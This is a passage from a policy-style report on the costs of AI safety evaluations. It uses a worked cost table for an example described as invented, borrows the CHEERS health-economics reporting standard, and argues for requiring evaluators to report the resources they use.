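|---|---|---|
| Final runs | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Pilot runs | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Failed and discarded runs | $0 | $8,000 |
| Expert time | $23,800 (200 hours) | $34,510 (290 hours) |
| Total | $59,800 | $83,510 |

The final runs cost $32,000, which was 38% of the evaluation's total cost. Another team that budgeted for a similar test using this figure alone would run out of money long before finishing.

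Unpublished tests can hide costs too. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* includes a question about whether evaluators tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. If a developer ran ten evaluations at $80,000 each and published two of them, readers would see $160,000 of the $800,000 it spent. They might also misjudge how often the tests found a problem.

Showing whether the evaluation was worth $83,510 would also require reporting the kinds of inputs used in the release example, such as the decision the test informed and the losses from missed dangers and false alarms. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers the decision and the severity of the real-world consequences, but not how those consequences compare with the cost of the test.

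None of these three projects can be used to estimate what percentage of safety evaluations include a cost-benefit analysis. The audit's cost field covers only resources, the repository collects results, and the 730 recommendations describe what people think evaluators should do, not what they have done. A larger version of the twelve-paper audit could provide an estimate if it added fields for the decision, the alternative to testing, the loss from each kind of error and the action taken afterwards.

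### Whether to require cost reporting

Health economists already have a standard for reporting this kind of comparison. The Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards, known as CHEERS, first appeared in 2013, and the 2022 version has 28 items. An extension called CHEERS-AI covers medical interventions that use AI, such as software that reads scans. It wasn't written for safety evaluations of AI models, but several items in the general standard would suit them:

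- **Perspective.** Authors say whose costs and benefits they counted. A test can be worth several times as much to society as to the developer that pays for it.
- **Comparator.** Authors say what they compared the intervention with. For a safety evaluation, this could be releasing the model without a test, holding it back or running a cheaper test.
- **Time horizon.** Authors say what period the analysis covers. An evaluator would have to estimate how long a result stays useful as new models appear.
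- **Price date.** Authors give the year of their prices. At the rates of decline described earlier, a result that cost $3,000 could cost $250 to $600 a year later.

CHEERS lists what authors should report about an analysis, but doesn't require them to do one. A paper can include every item and still rest on poor assumptions. A similar standard for AI would make analyses easier to check, but wouldn't by itself make evaluators produce them.

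There is a fairly strong case for requiring evaluators to report at least the resources they use. Software can record most of the computing costs, and evaluators who pay experts by the hour already have to track their time. The figures would help other teams plan and would help readers spot tests with budgets too small to reveal what a model can do. Funders could also see whether several evaluators were paying for the same work.

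One objection is that new forms often go unused. *Evaluation Cards* says this of earlier documentation schemes, which asked evaluators to re-enter by hand information they had already published. It therefore fills in as much as it can automatically and shows readers what is missing, without grading evaluators. Automatic entry would work for token counts, but not for expert hours unless someone had recorded them.

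Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for some tests. A developer may not want rivals to know how much computing power it can spare or what it pays specialists. For a test of hacking ability, publishing the cost of each successful attack could also help criminals judge whether they could afford one. Evaluators could address both problems by publishing a range and giving the exact figures to a regulator or independent auditor. A range of $50,000 to $100,000 is less precise, but it would still let readers tell a small test from a large one.

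Dollar figures can also mislead when evaluators put different prices on free access to models. Reporting tokens and hours separately from dollars avoids much of this problem, because readers can apply their own prices. It also keeps the figures useful after prices change.

The case for requiring a full cost-benefit analysis is weaker. Health economists can often compare treatments by the cost of an extra year of life in good health, and a health service deciding whether to fund a drug can demand the analysis from its manufacturer. Safety evaluators have no agreed unit of benefit, and a developer testing its own model usually has no outside buyer who can insist on an analysis. A developer required to produce one could assume a low probability of danger and conclude that an inconvenient test wasn't worth running. Critics could challenge that assumption if it were published, but they would have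 no record of past disasters to prove it wrong.

A more modest rule could require evaluators to report the resources they used, name the decision the test informs and later report what the decision-maker did. Naming the decision takes only a few sentences and doesn't require estimating the cost of a catastrophe. For expensive tests, evaluators could add a break-even calculation instead of a single estimate of value. In the release example, the 40% overrun from the invented account would raise the lowest prior probability of danger at which the test pays for itself only from 0.164% to 0.165%, but an overrun of that size matters a great deal to a team planning the next test.
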